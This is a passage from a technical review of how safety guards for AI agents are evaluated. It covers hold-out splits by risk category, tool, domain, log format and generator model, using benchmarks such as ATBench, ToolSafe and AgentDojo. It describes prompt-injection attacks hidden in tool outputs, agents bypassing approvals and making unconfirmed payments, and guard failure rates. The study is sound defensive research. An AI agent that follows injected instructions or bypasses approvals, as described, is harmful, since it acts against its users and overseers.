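**Categories and combinations.** With 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, there are 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible combinations. The choir scenario might be internal failure, unconfirmed action and lost opportunity. Two quite different tests are possible:

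- In a category hold-out, developers remove every combination that contains a chosen category. This means 80 combinations for a failure mode, 112 for a harm and 140 for a risk source.
- In a combination hold-out, they remove only selected combinations, and every category in them still appears in training as part of others.

For a combination hold-out, a guard might train on prompt injections that lead to privacy leaks and on unconfirmed actions that lose money, then be tested on a prompt injection that leads to an unconfirmed payment. This measures whether the guard can recognize a new combination of familiar risks, but not whether it would recognize a failure mode it had never seen, so authors shouldn't describe a good result as success on new risks.

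Developers can make the combination test harder by holding out all ten combinations that share a pair, such as prompt injection with unconfirmed action, whatever the harm. Holding out only a single triple is an easier test because the guard may still have trained on each pair within it.

A random split of such a pool already contains a partial combination hold-out. The benchmark from Li and colleagues has 497 unsafe trajectories, so at least 623 of the 1,120 combinations don't occur in it at all. Suppose a training set has 1,000 unsafe trajectories and the pipeline draws every combination equally often. The chance that a given combination is missing from training is

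$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1120}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.41.$$

About 41% of unsafe test trajectories would then have a combination that, by chance, was absent from the guard's training data. In a real pool the share is lower, because some combinations are common and others make no sense. Even so, authors could report separate scores for seen and unseen combinations without training another model.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) applies a similar idea to written policies. Its dataset pairs each policy with agent trajectories from the policy's own subdomain and from up to two others, to test whether a guard can apply the policy outside its own subdomain. The full construction makes over 314,000 pairs from 733 trajectories, so each trajectory appears in more than 400 pairs on average. Splitting the pairs at random would put almost every trajectory in both the training and test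 sets.

A category held out on one axis can still reach the training set through the others. If developers hold out the failure mode "unauthorized disclosure", the training set still contains privacy harms, including cases where the agent sends a private file to the wrong address, which count as "wrong tool parameters". Both failures put private data in a stranger's hands, so a guard that has learned to spot this will do well on the held-out category. Similarly, if developers hold out privacy harm, the guard still trains on disclosures whose main harm was financial or reputational.

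Allowing only one label per axis adds to this. When several labels fit, the annotators choose the one most central to the chain of events. If an agent skips a confirmation and then reveals a password, the trajectory may count only as a disclosure. It would then stay in the training set when developers hold out unconfirmed actions, even though it contains one.

The test still has some value despite these leaks, since real new risks will also share sources and harms with old ones. But it then measures performance on a new failure mode with familiar harms. Authors can show the overlap by publishing a table of how often the held-out category's usual sources and harms still appear in the training data.

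### When the labels are wrong

Holding out a risk category separates training data from test data only as well as the category labels do, and the boundaries between categories are hard to draw. *AgentDoG* criticizes flat taxonomies for listing prompt injection beside unauthorized access, because only the first is a source of risk. Yet the paper describes unauthorized access as a harm in one place and as an agent behavior in another.

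Li and colleagues measured the problem. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety each labeled the same 50 unsafe trajectories, using the full definitions. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for risk source, 84.7% for harm and only 67.3% for failure mode, where the individual scores were 70%, 60% and 72%. (These figures compare each student with the benchmark, not the students with one another.)

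The audit that produced those final labels corrected 64 risk sources, 67 failure modes and 34 harms, for a total of 165 corrections. Roughly 13% of the failure-mode labels were therefore wrong before people checked them. A developer who splits an unaudited pool should expect errors on at least this scale.

Wrong labels damage a hold-out in two places. Some members of the held-out category stay in training under another name, and some scenarios from familiar categories end up in the test set. Let $f$ be the share of test scenarios that really belong to familiar categories. Let $s_{\text{new}}$ be the score the guard would get on the held-out category after a clean removal, and $s_{\text{fam}}$ its score on familiar categories. If the members left in training add $\ell$ points on the held-out category, then

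$$s_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)(s_{\text{new}} + \ell) + f \cdot s_{\text{fam}}.$$

Suppose a pool has 200 scenarios labeled with each of the 14 failure modes, all of them unsafe. When one failure mode is held out, suppose 13.5% of its scenarios, about 27, stay in training because they are mislabeled, and about 27 of the 200 test scenarios actually belong to other failure modes. If the guard scores 90% on failure modes it was trained on and would score 70% on a truly new one, the mislabeled test scenarios alone raise the measured score to 72.7%. If training on the 27 leftover scenarios also raises the guard's score on the held-out failure mode from 70% to 75%, the measured score reaches 77.0%, and the gap appears to be 13 points instead of 20.

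If the disagreement rate were 32.7%, as it was among the students, misfiled trajectories alone would raise the score to 76.5%. Two careful people can reasonably put the same trajectory in different categories, so disagreement doesn't always mean error. But a disputed trajectory affects a hold-out in much the same way as a misfiled one, because it resembles both categories.

The errors also aren't spread evenly. In one example from Li and colleagues, the agent chose a malicious tool, and all four models asked to diagnose the failure gave it a broader label, such as an unconfirmed action. Developers who know which categories get confused can hold them out together, or hold out one and drop the other from both training and test.

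A more thorough method is to let each scenario have several labels when making the split, even if it has only one for scoring. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) does this in experiments that use examples from one harm category, X, to remove some of a model's weights, then test the effect on another category, Y. A judge model lists every category that applies to each request. The researchers keep requests that belong to X and not to Y, and check by hand that none from Y remain. They also remove any test request from Y that also belongs to X. They run the experiment only if at least 50 examples are left, so the filtering can rule out some pairs of categories.

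The pipeline draws a trajectory's risk categories before writing it, and these labels are far more reliable than ones a model assigns afterward, so developers can't easily do without them. Even with the full list of categories in the prompt, GPT-5.4 picked the same failure mode as the benchmark for only 13.5% of the unsafe trajectories, the same harm for 30.2% and the same risk source for 33.6%.

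### Rules that nobody taught

A common objection is that category hold-outs are unfair, because some rules are arbitrary and nobody could infer them from other rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) mentions that Air Canada was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Offering a refund isn't harmful in general, so a guard trained on malware, threats and stolen passwords couldn't infer that this airline forbids it, and a low score would only reflect missing information.

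Copyright is probably a case of this kind. Of the four topics removed from the prompt classifier's training data, it was the only one on which the classifier clearly did worse. Whether a request infringes copyright depends on who owns a text and what the law allows, and little of that is visible in the request. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which tests fine-tuned models on held-out types of harm, leaves copyright out because even its fully safety-trained comparison models did badly on it. Removing the other three topics caused no notable drop, presumably because a model can recognize many harms from general knowledge and from the ten categories that remained.

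The objection is right about what a low score means, but the test is still needed because users will meet risks that the developers didn't teach the guard, and they need to know how it handles them. Authors can answer the objection by reporting taught and untaught categories separately and saying which untaught ones a sensible person could recognize without a rulebook. A single average over taught and untaught categories hides the weakness on the untaught ones and penalizes the model for not applying rules it couldn't have known.

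Another answer is to give the guard the rule at test time. Developers then hold out the wording and content of particular rules, and the test measures whether the guard can apply a rule it receives only at test time. Hoover and colleagues built a training set from about 5,000 rules, combined into 40,000 policies for chatbots, and a separate test set of 543 conversations called DynaBench, with no individual rule appearing in both. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) later compared Hoover and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter guard with Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard of the same size. The first judged 80.1% of DynaBench correctly and Qwen3Guard 51.9%, so guards can learn to follow new rules fairly well.

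Part of this skill is still tied to the training data. Feng and colleagues trained a guard that reads a policy and an agent's trajectory and lists the violated rules. They kept related variants of each example in the same split, which is a weaker separation than having no rules in common across splits. On their own test set, their 4-billion-parameter guard was correct 89.3% of the time, 22 points above the DynaGuard model of that size (67.3%). On DynaBench, their guard scored 71.8%, 2.4 points below DynaGuard (74.2%). Unfamiliar rules explain only part of this change, because DynaBench contains conversations, while the other test set consists largely of agent trajectories.

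The clearest comparison of taught and untaught policies comes from image moderation. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained guards that receive an image with seven active policies, one for each risk category, and decide whether the image breaks any of them. Half of the 2,000 test cases use policies from the families seen in training, and half use 12 held-out policy definitions. They gave the same cases to other models and to people, which helps to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty:

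| | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | −16.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | −25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | +2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | −7.6 |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | +2.0 |

People and two of the three general models did slightly or clearly better on the held-out policies, so those cases don't seem to be harder. Most of the trained guards' drop is therefore probably due to their unfamiliarity with these policies. The two guards perform almost equally on familiar policies, but the larger one is much better at applying a new policy. Song and colleagues also report averages over both halves, 78.1% and 73.8%, which make the difference look modest.

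The results also depend on the metric. Song and colleagues calculate a paired score, which measures whether a guard correctly changes its verdict when the same image comes with a different policy. This score fell from 73.8 to 70.4 for the larger guard and from 79.0 to 50.5 for the smaller one.

Some tests give the model even more help. *SafeVision* (2025) evaluates an image guard on eight categories absent from its training data, including gambling and cults, but gives it a written policy and four worked examples in text. The guard did about as well as general models and much better than other specialized guards. This result is useful to customers who can write such a prompt, but after four examples the category is no longer entirely new to the guard.

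None of this covers a risk for which nobody has written a policy. Jiang and colleagues' guard selects a policy from a library before judging a trajectory, and they acknowledge assuming that the library contains one that applies. That assumption may not hold in deployment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production, and lists harmful categories the guardrail was never trained on as one of the two threats that most often get past it. For example, the guardrail let through requests for help running gambling operations because their wording was unremarkable and it had no training on the topic.

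Sangfor looks for such gaps by measuring how far each conversation lies from its 10 nearest neighbors in the training data. It keeps those that are more distant than 99% of the training examples are from one another. People then decide whether a cluster of these conversations is a new type of harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Developers could apply the same measurement to a category hold-out before training. If most of the held-out scenarios have close neighbors in the training set, the category differs from the training data mainly in its label.

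## Holding out tools, domains and execution environments

When developers hold out a risk category, the tools stay the same. A guard may face an unfamiliar risk in the choir's calendar, but it has already read hundreds of calls to that calendar in training. Developers can hold out the surroundings as well, at three levels:

- Unseen tool definitions: the test uses tools with new names, arguments and descriptions for much the same work. The choir, say, has moved to a different calendar service.
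- Unseen domains or tool suites: the agent now handles bank transfers instead of rehearsals, so the records, the everyday tasks and the possible accidents are new as well.
- Unseen execution settings: the agent runs inside another kind of program, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. Its log has a different format and may record facts that the training logs never contained, such as whether a person approved a command.

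Tests on unseen tools and domains go back at least to ToolBench (2023), which now supplies the tools for several pools of safety data. ToolBench tested agents on new instructions for tools seen in training, new tools from categories seen in training, and tools from unseen categories. It measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they acted safely.

### Dividing the tools before generation

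Developers can't easily hold out individual tools after generating the scenarios, because most scenarios use several. Suppose each scenario uses four tools picked at random from the library, and developers hold out 20% of the tools. About 41% of scenarios ($0.8^4$) would use only training tools, 0.16% ($0.2^4$) would use only held-out tools, and the other 59% would mix the two and belong in neither set. A pool of 4,000 scenarios would leave about 1,640 for training and 6 for testing.

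It takes much less work to divide the tool library first and generate scenarios from each part separately. Holding out whole suites also keeps training and test tools apart, as long as each scenario stays within one suite. Either way, developers should count a scenario's listed tools as part of it even if the agent never calls them, since their descriptions may be in the guard's input too.

Holding out tools also requires a rule for when two tools are different. *AgentDoG* counts 180 tools in ASSE-Safety, the larger part of ASSEBench, while Li and colleagues count 903, presumably because the two papers use different rules. A split by name alone would treat "search_events" and "find_events" as separate tools even if they did the same thing, so training a guard on one and testing it on the other would hardly test it on a new tool.

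### A separate tool library for AgentDoG

*AgentDoG* separates training and test tools before generating trajectories. The synthetic dataset used to train its guard contains over 100,000 trajectories and draws on about 10,000 tools. The researchers generated the test set with the same pipeline and three-part taxonomy, but used a separate library of 2,292 tool definitions, none of which are in the training library. This test set, now known as ATBench500, contains 500 trajectories, half safe and half unsafe.

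They also tested the guard on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, which come from other teams. The table compares the version built on Qwen3-4B with the same model before guard training:

| Test set | Base model | AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench500 | 61.6% | 92.8% | 31.2 |
| R-Judge | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.4 |
| ASSE-Safety | 60.9% | 80.4% | 19.5 |

The guard clearly learned something that doesn't depend on particular tools. The paper reports no matching test with the training library, so we don't know how much better the guard would do with familiar tools. The difference can't be very large, though, because on an equally hard test a gain of 7.2 points would bring the guard to 100% accuracy.

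The shared pipeline may still have helped. The researchers trained two more versions of the guard, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three versions gained most on ATBench500, by 28 to 38 points, compared with 19 to 26 on the two outside benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from the outside benchmarks' own labeling rules, which the guard never learned.

The pipeline also has a step that could reveal the label regardless of the tools used. After the last action, it writes a short summary of the outcome and includes it in the trajectory with the messages and tool calls. The summary describes the attempted attack and how the agent countered it if the trajectory is safe, or how the attack succeeded if it is unsafe. If the guard reads these summaries, it could learn to rely on stock phrases in them, a shortcut that would also work on ATBench500. The summaries can't make the label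 completely obvious, since Gemini-3-Flash, which had no such training, missed 48% of the unsafe trajectories. But a trained guard can pick up regularities that a general model would overlook.

### The same guard on the later ATBench

Li and colleagues later released the 1,000-trajectory version of ATBench, and the guard's accuracy dropped to 64.0%. Other models changed by very different amounts:

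| Model | ATBench500 | ATBench, 1,000 cases | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 64.0% | −28.8 |
| Its base model | 61.6% | 55.7% | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 59.2% | −25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 69.0% | −21.0 |
| ShieldAgent, another guard | 76.0% | 62.5% | −13.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |

Estimates of how much of AgentDoG's drop comes from lost familiarity, rather than from the new set being harder, depend almost entirely on which other model is used to measure the added difficulty. Lost familiarity would account for 3.4 points with Qwen3-235B as the comparison, 7.8 with GPT-5.2, 22.9 with the base model and 29.6 with Gemini-3-Flash.

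None of these is a good control. The base model was already not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so it couldn't fall much further. GPT-5.2 was one of four models that voted on the labels of ATBench500, which may have raised its earlier score. Gemini-3-Flash kept the same accuracy while making quite different mistakes, as the published precision and recall make it possible to calculate:

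| Model | Unsafe cases missed, earlier → later | False alarms on safe cases, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 4% → 11% | 10% → 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% → 21% | 18% → 41% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 48% → 29% | 1% → 18% |

All three models raised far more false alarms on the later set, so its safe trajectories probably look more suspicious in general. AgentDoG was the worst affected, and false alarms make up about 85% of its errors there. A company that used this guard on such trajectories would get alarms on most of its agents' harmless work, which an accuracy of 64% doesn't make obvious.

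Length is another candidate, because the average trajectory grew from about 1,520 to 3,950 tokens, although the average number of turns barely changed (8.97 to 9.01). Some of the later trajectories also have a delayed trigger. The agent sets something up in an early episode, such as a group of support staff with an ID number, and a new request in a later episode depends on it, so the guard has to connect two distant parts of the log.

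Li and colleagues tried to separate these sources of difficulty by scoring models on small subsets. AgentDoG caught 98% of the cases with long contexts and delayed triggers, compared with 88% of all unsafe cases, but this doesn't rule out length as a source of difficulty. The subsets apparently contain only unsafe trajectories, since Qwen3-Guard, which almost never flags anything, scored 0% on every one. They therefore can't show whether long trajectories cause AgentDoG's false alarms. AgentDoG also flags about three-quarters of the entire benchmark, so it should do well on any set of unsafe cases.

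New tools are the least likely explanation for the drop, since every tool in ATBench500 was already new to the guard. The later set may even include tools the guard was trained on. Li and colleagues don't mention excluding AgentDoG's training tools, and both libraries draw on ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. They removed near-duplicates from their own pool, but this doesn't remove tools that appear in a guard's training data. ToolBench has more than 16,000 interfaces. If AgentDoG's 10,000 tools all came from there, a tool drawn at random from ToolBench would be in the training library about six times in ten. The real overlap could be higher or lower, but without a stated split, readers shouldn't treat the 64.0% as a score on unseen tools.

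A guard's familiarity with other features of the old pipeline could still affect its results. For example, Li and colleagues list no component that summarizes the outcome, so a guard that relied on the old pipeline's summaries would have lost its best clue.

Some evidence suggests that the later set is also harder. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes a newer 4-billion-parameter guard trained on about 1,000 selected examples from an expanded version of the pipeline. The guard scored 72.4% on the later ATBench, and a variant also trained to diagnose the type of risk scored 78.4%. If unfamiliar output from the pipeline explained the whole drop, training on similar output should have brought the score back to around 90%. The comparison is loose because the newer guard has a different base model and a much smaller training set.

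A cleaner experiment would keep the guard fixed and change one feature at a time. For instance, developers could run the new pipeline at the old length, once with the tools from the training data and once with new ones.

### Training on three domains and testing on seven

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard, TS-Guard, on whole domains that it hadn't trained on. TS-Guard receives the user's request, the history, the tool descriptions and a single proposed tool call, and rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe before it runs.

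The TS-Bench benchmark combines logs from four existing datasets. The training split has 2,193 steps. Of these, 673 come from AgentAlign, a dataset for training agents to refuse harmful requests, and 1,520 come from three domains of Agent Security Bench (ASB): academic search, autonomous driving and system administration. ASB has ten domains, each with its own agent and 40 attack tools. The other seven, including finance, law and medicine, are in the test split, along with AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

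The main results count controversial calls as unsafe. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common verdict:

| Test source | Most common verdict | Base model | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven unseen domains | 51.6% | 52.10% | 94.97% |
| AgentHarm | 71.8% | 67.99% | 84.81% |
| AgentDojo | 71.1% | 43.97% | 91.72% |

TS-Guard improved on the base model everywhere. Its gain of almost 48 points on AgentDojo came entirely from fewer false alarms. The base model flagged about 78% of safe calls there and TS-Guard about 7%, but the share of unsafe calls caught also fell, from 99% to 89%.

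TS-Guard beat a baseline that always chooses the most common verdict by 43 points on the unseen ASB domains, but by only 21 on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentHarm. The unseen ASB domains have new tasks and attack tools, but in all ten ASB domains the attacker's instruction is either attached to the user's request or hidden in a tool's output. Mou and colleagues also wrote separate labeling rules for each source dataset, so the ASB test uses rules that TS-Guard was trained on. The 94.97% is good evidence that TS-Guard can recognize ASB attacks in unfamiliar domains, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an attack of another design on a medical agent.

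The results on the outside benchmarks also depend on how the middle rating, "controversial", is treated. When controversial calls count as safe, TS-Guard's accuracy on AgentHarm falls to 64.84%, below the base model's 74.28%. The same change reduces the share of unsafe calls that TS-Guard catches on AgentDojo from 89% to 53%. AgentDojo has no controversial labels, so TS-Guard must have rated more than a third of the unsafe calls there as only controversial. A developer who blocks only calls rated unsafe would therefore let nearly half of the attacks through.

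#### Measuring the overlap

Mou and colleagues checked for leakage by turning the user request and tool descriptions of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the most similar training step for every test step. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and they took anything below 0.9 as a sign of no leakage.

| Test source | Closest training source | Average similarity to nearest training step | Test steps with similarity below 0.8 |
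|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven unseen domains | ASB, three domains | 0.777 | 77.6% |
| AgentHarm | AgentAlign | 0.783 | 69.5% |
| AgentDojo | AgentAlign | 0.751 | 92.6% |

No test step reached 0.9 on this measure, so the test set has no near-copies of training steps when requests and tools are compared together. The requests are more similar when compared without tool descriptions, with 59% of the ASB test steps scoring 0.8 or above against at least one training step.

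Mou and colleagues add that steps within the training set are much more similar to each other, with average similarities of 0.93 and 0.99 for its two sources. That comparison probably makes the split look cleaner than it is, because several steps can come from one trajectory and share the same request and tools.

The check also leaves out the history and the proposed call, where an injected instruction and the agent's reaction to it appear. So two attacks could be worded almost identically in a bank and a hospital and still count as distant. The similarities don't predict the scores either. AgentHarm is the closest of the three sources to the training data but has the lowest accuracy. Text similarity is useful for finding copies but is a poor measure of how hard transfer to a new domain will be.

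#### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard by reinforcement learning rather than by supervised fine-tuning, partly because earlier work had found that it generalizes better. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Here it wrote 16 answers of its own for each case, and the training made the better ones more probable. Each answer contained some reasoning and three verdicts: whether the user's request is harmful ($h$), whether the proposed call is connected to an injected attack ($v$), and how safe the call is ($y$). The reward was

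$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat h \neq h] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat v \neq v] - \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{1}[\hat y \neq y],$$

so an answer lost a third of a point for each wrong verdict.

Reinforcement learning alone generalized better to the test trajectories than supervised training did, with or without reinforcement learning afterward. Mou and colleagues suggest that supervised training made the model's answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to learn from. Rewarding all three verdicts worked better than rewarding only the safety rating.

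This result is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on familiar domains. A method could do better on unseen domains simply because it does better on every domain. Separating the two explanations would require scoring both methods on new cases from the three training domains as well, then comparing how much each method's score drops on unseen domains.

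### New log formats

*AgentDoG 1.5* tests its guards on separate benchmarks for OpenClaw, an assistant that works across a user's applications, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both agents produce logs that are quite different from the tool-use trajectories discussed so far. ATBench-Claw has 500 trajectories, 296 of them unsafe, with records of sessions, installed skills, approvals and message channels. ATBench-Codex also has 500, half of them unsafe, and pairs each conversation with a structured record of the agent's work on a code repository.

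The logs also differ in what they record. Suppose an assistant sends a payment that needed the owner's approval. An ordinary tool-use log would show only a successful payment, while an OpenClaw log can also show that nobody approved it. A guard trained without approval fields may overlook the one that makes this payment unsafe. The new settings also add risk categories, such as approval bypass in OpenClaw and destructive changes to a workspace in Codex. A score on either benchmark therefore depends on how the guard handles both a new format and new kinds of failure.

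The 4-billion-parameter guard was correct 84.0% of the time on ATBench-Claw and 80.0% on ATBench-Codex. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 78.4% and 70.2%. The variant that also diagnoses risks did best, with 87.6% and 84.4%.

*AgentDoG 1.5* presents this as generalization across execution environments, but the guards had already trained on trajectories in the Codex and OpenClaw formats. Their training examples also came from a pool that covers 15 risk sources and 21 failure modes, compared with 8 and 14 in the original taxonomy, so it probably included many of the new risks. The scores show that a small guard can adapt to a new setting with little data. This is useful to a developer who can collect such data, but the scores don't show how the guard would handle a setting it hadn't trained on.

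Developers could measure that by testing the guard three times: without adaptation, after training on harmless logs in the new format, and after training on both safe and unsafe logs. Improvement between the first and second tests would mostly reflect the format, and improvement between the second and third would mostly reflect the new risks. Developers should also report unusable answers separately, because counting them as wrong verdicts would confuse a formatting problem with poor judgment of risk. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives no scores for the two smallest base models because too few of their answers followed the required format.

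An alternative is to convert every log to one familiar format. Li and colleagues use a unified representation so that differences between agent programs don't affect their comparison. This works if the conversion keeps the relevant evidence. If the common format has no place to record an approval, no guard can correctly judge a case that depends on one.

A live test in *AgentDoG 1.5* comes closer to deployment. The guard read the record of an OpenClaw agent's work and could block its final reply, on cases from three other benchmarks:

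| Benchmark | Unsafe replies without a guard | With AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | With Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, prompt theft only | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

The guard helped on all three benchmarks, but it still let through 70 unsafe replies on AgentHazard and 15 on CIK-Bench. Llama Guard, an older model for moderating conversations, did about as well on the two small benchmarks but had no effect on the large one. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless replies each guard blocked.

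### Agents that complete fewer tasks and fewer attacks

A new environment tests whether an agent can resist attacks and still do its job. AgentDojo measures both, with 97 user tasks in four suites (banking, travel, workspace and Slack).

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports these results for agents built on Qwen3.5-4B. The last column divides attack success by benign task success:

| Training | Benign tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attack success per 100 points of task success |
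|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.19% | 10.48% | 13.6 |
| Ordinary tool-use data | 36.06% | 4.84% | 13.4 |
| The same plus filtered safety data | 42.53% | 0.67% | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 80.51% | 4.61% | 5.7 |
| Filtered safety data, then reinforcement learning | 52.96% | 2.79% | 5.3 |

The second row shows that attack success can fall without the agent becoming more careful. This agent was trained on 50,000 ordinary trajectories from ToolBench, ToolAlpaca and a similar collection, ToolACE, with no safety examples. Attack success still fell by more than half, but success on benign tasks fell in almost exactly the same proportion, because the agent had become worse at using AgentDojo's tools for both the user and the attacker.

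Adding the safety data cut attack success from 4.84% with ordinary data alone to 0.67%, while benign success rose slightly. A reader who compared only the first and third rows might wrongly credit the safety data with the entire fall in attack success or blame it for the loss of usefulness.

The result was less encouraging on AgentDyn, another prompt injection benchmark. Filtered safety training cut attack success from 12.08% to 0.97%, but it also cut success on benign tasks from 49.44% to 6.11%. Attacks succeeded less often mainly because the agent completed so few tasks of any kind.

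The same training raised the agent's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool use, from 76.04% to 81.12%. A developer who measured usefulness only on BFCL would have concluded that the agent had lost none. Tool-use ability can depend on the environment as much as safety does, so developers need to measure both in the same held-out environment.

Attack success can fall without a loss of usefulness. For the agent trained only with reinforcement learning, attack success on AgentDojo fell by more than half while task success held steady. This agent trained in simulated environments with 323 tools from 16 domains, where its actions affected what happened next, whereas the supervised agents learned from finished trajectories. However, its benign task success fell to 19.44% on AgentDyn, so the advantage didn't carry over to every new environment.

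Mou and colleagues left the agent unchanged, but before each risky tool call they gave it TS-Guard's explanation of the risk. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 56.16% to 1.16% and user task completion rose from 26.87% to 42.78%. Stopping the agent at the first alarm kept attack success similarly low, at 0.95%, but the agent completed only 20.79% of the tasks. Attacks often distract an agent from the user's request, so a guard that returns it to that request can both reduce attack success and increase task completion.

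### How many tools to train on

Training on a wider variety of tools should help agents handle new ones. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps. The study covers success on ordinary tasks, not safety, but it is far larger than any safety study discussed here, with 458,752 generated tasks and 849 trained models.

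Their pipeline, SynthAPI, has a language model write complete apps, such as a shop or a messaging service, as working code with a database. The 64 apps fall into eight categories, and a typical app has 144 functions the agent can call. Because the tools run, a program can check whether the agent completed its task. Szot and colleagues varied the number of apps $A$, the number of task instructions per app $T$, the number of different starting databases per instruction $S$, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database $D$. The number of training tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$.

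The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. For a model with 9 billion parameters, 8 apps were best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were best with 4,096 or more. Szot and colleagues suspect that models learn more from a small dataset when it concentrates on a few tools. With more data, the models trained on 8 apps stopped improving at a much lower level.

They summarize the results in a formula for the predicted score:

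$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big) \cdot \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and databases. The second describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of instructions per app grows. Adding more instructions for the same apps helps less and less because the second factor can't exceed 1.

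Szot and colleagues fitted the formula without the largest training runs, then used it to predict their results. The average error was 0.029 on a scale where 0 is the untrained model's result and 1 is the best result of any model, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. The formula multiplies $A$, $S$ and $D$, so it assumes that doubling the apps raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the databases. The good fit makes this a reasonable approximation, at least for this pipeline.

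The study also compares new apps from the same pipeline with outside benchmarks. These are AppWorld, where an agent works across nine simulated apps, a part of BFCL with longer conversations, and ASTRA-Bench, which gives the agent a detailed user profile. The success rates below are for the 9-billion-parameter model. The two middle columns have the same number of training tasks, 32,768:

| Test | No training | 32 apps, many instructions | 64 apps, fewer instructions, more varied data | Full dataset, four passes |
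|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps, same pipeline | 1.5% | 56.0% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| AppWorld, harder part | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.3% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 53.6% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 76.8% |

Training with 64 apps and more varied data raised success by 61.5 points on new apps from the same pipeline and by 3.7 to 29.8 points on the outside benchmarks. AgentDoG shows a weaker version of this pattern. In both cases, the improvement was largest on the test from the same pipeline as the training data, even though the tools in that test were new.

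A tool hold-out from the same pipeline can miss real progress as well as exaggerate it, as the last column shows. The full dataset added 20.8 points on AppWorld but only 1 on the pipeline's own new apps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success on the new apps fell by 3 points while AppWorld rose by 21.4. The new-app test has just 100 tasks in four apps, so small changes in it mean little. Even so, a team that relied on it would have seen no reason to use the larger dataset.

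Szot and colleagues also cite earlier results for models trained on ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, two of the collections used in AgentDoG 1.5's ordinary tool-use data. In seven of eight comparisons on AppWorld, these models did worse than the same models without that training. This fits the collapse on AgentDojo and suggests that the cause is partly the collections themselves, since a language model generated their tool outputs instead of working software. Including a large number of tool names in the training data doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to handle tools whose state changes as it acts.

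Nobody has shown that the formula applies to safety training or to guards, which only read about tools. If it does, part of any drop in score on a held-out tool suite could come from the reduced variety of the training data, even if replacement scenarios keep the number of scenarios the same. In the pool with ten suites, a model tested on banking would train on the other nine. The comparison model should train on banking and eight others, so that both models train on the same number of suites but only one has seen banking.

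## Holding out the model that wrote the scenarios

Developers who hold out the banking tools may still use the same language model to write the new scenarios. A guard that has learned that model's style will have an advantage on the test set too. In deployment, the text comes from people, working software and whichever model runs the agent. A generator hold-out therefore tests the guard on scenarios from a language model that wrote none of the training data.

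### The models behind one scenario

Different models may write a scenario's plan, dialogue and tool outputs, filter the scenario and label it. Some pipelines also add rationales that explain each label, so that the guard learns to reason before it answers. If developers replace only the model that writes the dialogue, the new scenarios still use the same planner's plots and are filtered and labeled by the same models.

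Two related pipelines show how the jobs can be divided. One produced ATBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, and the other produced the training data for the guards in *AgentDoG 1.5*:

| Job | ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 training data |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | The researchers | The researchers, who extended it for new kinds of agent |
| Plan | A planner component | A planner component |
| Dialogue, tool calls, tool outputs | Qwen3-235B-A22B | A model that the description of the pipeline doesn't name |
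| Filter | Fixed rules and a language model | Fixed rules and a language model |
| Labels | Set in the plan, checked by the filter, corrected by people | Set in the plan, checked by the filter |
| Rationales | None | GPT-5.4 |
| Final selection | None after the human audit | A method that estimates how each example would change a reference model |

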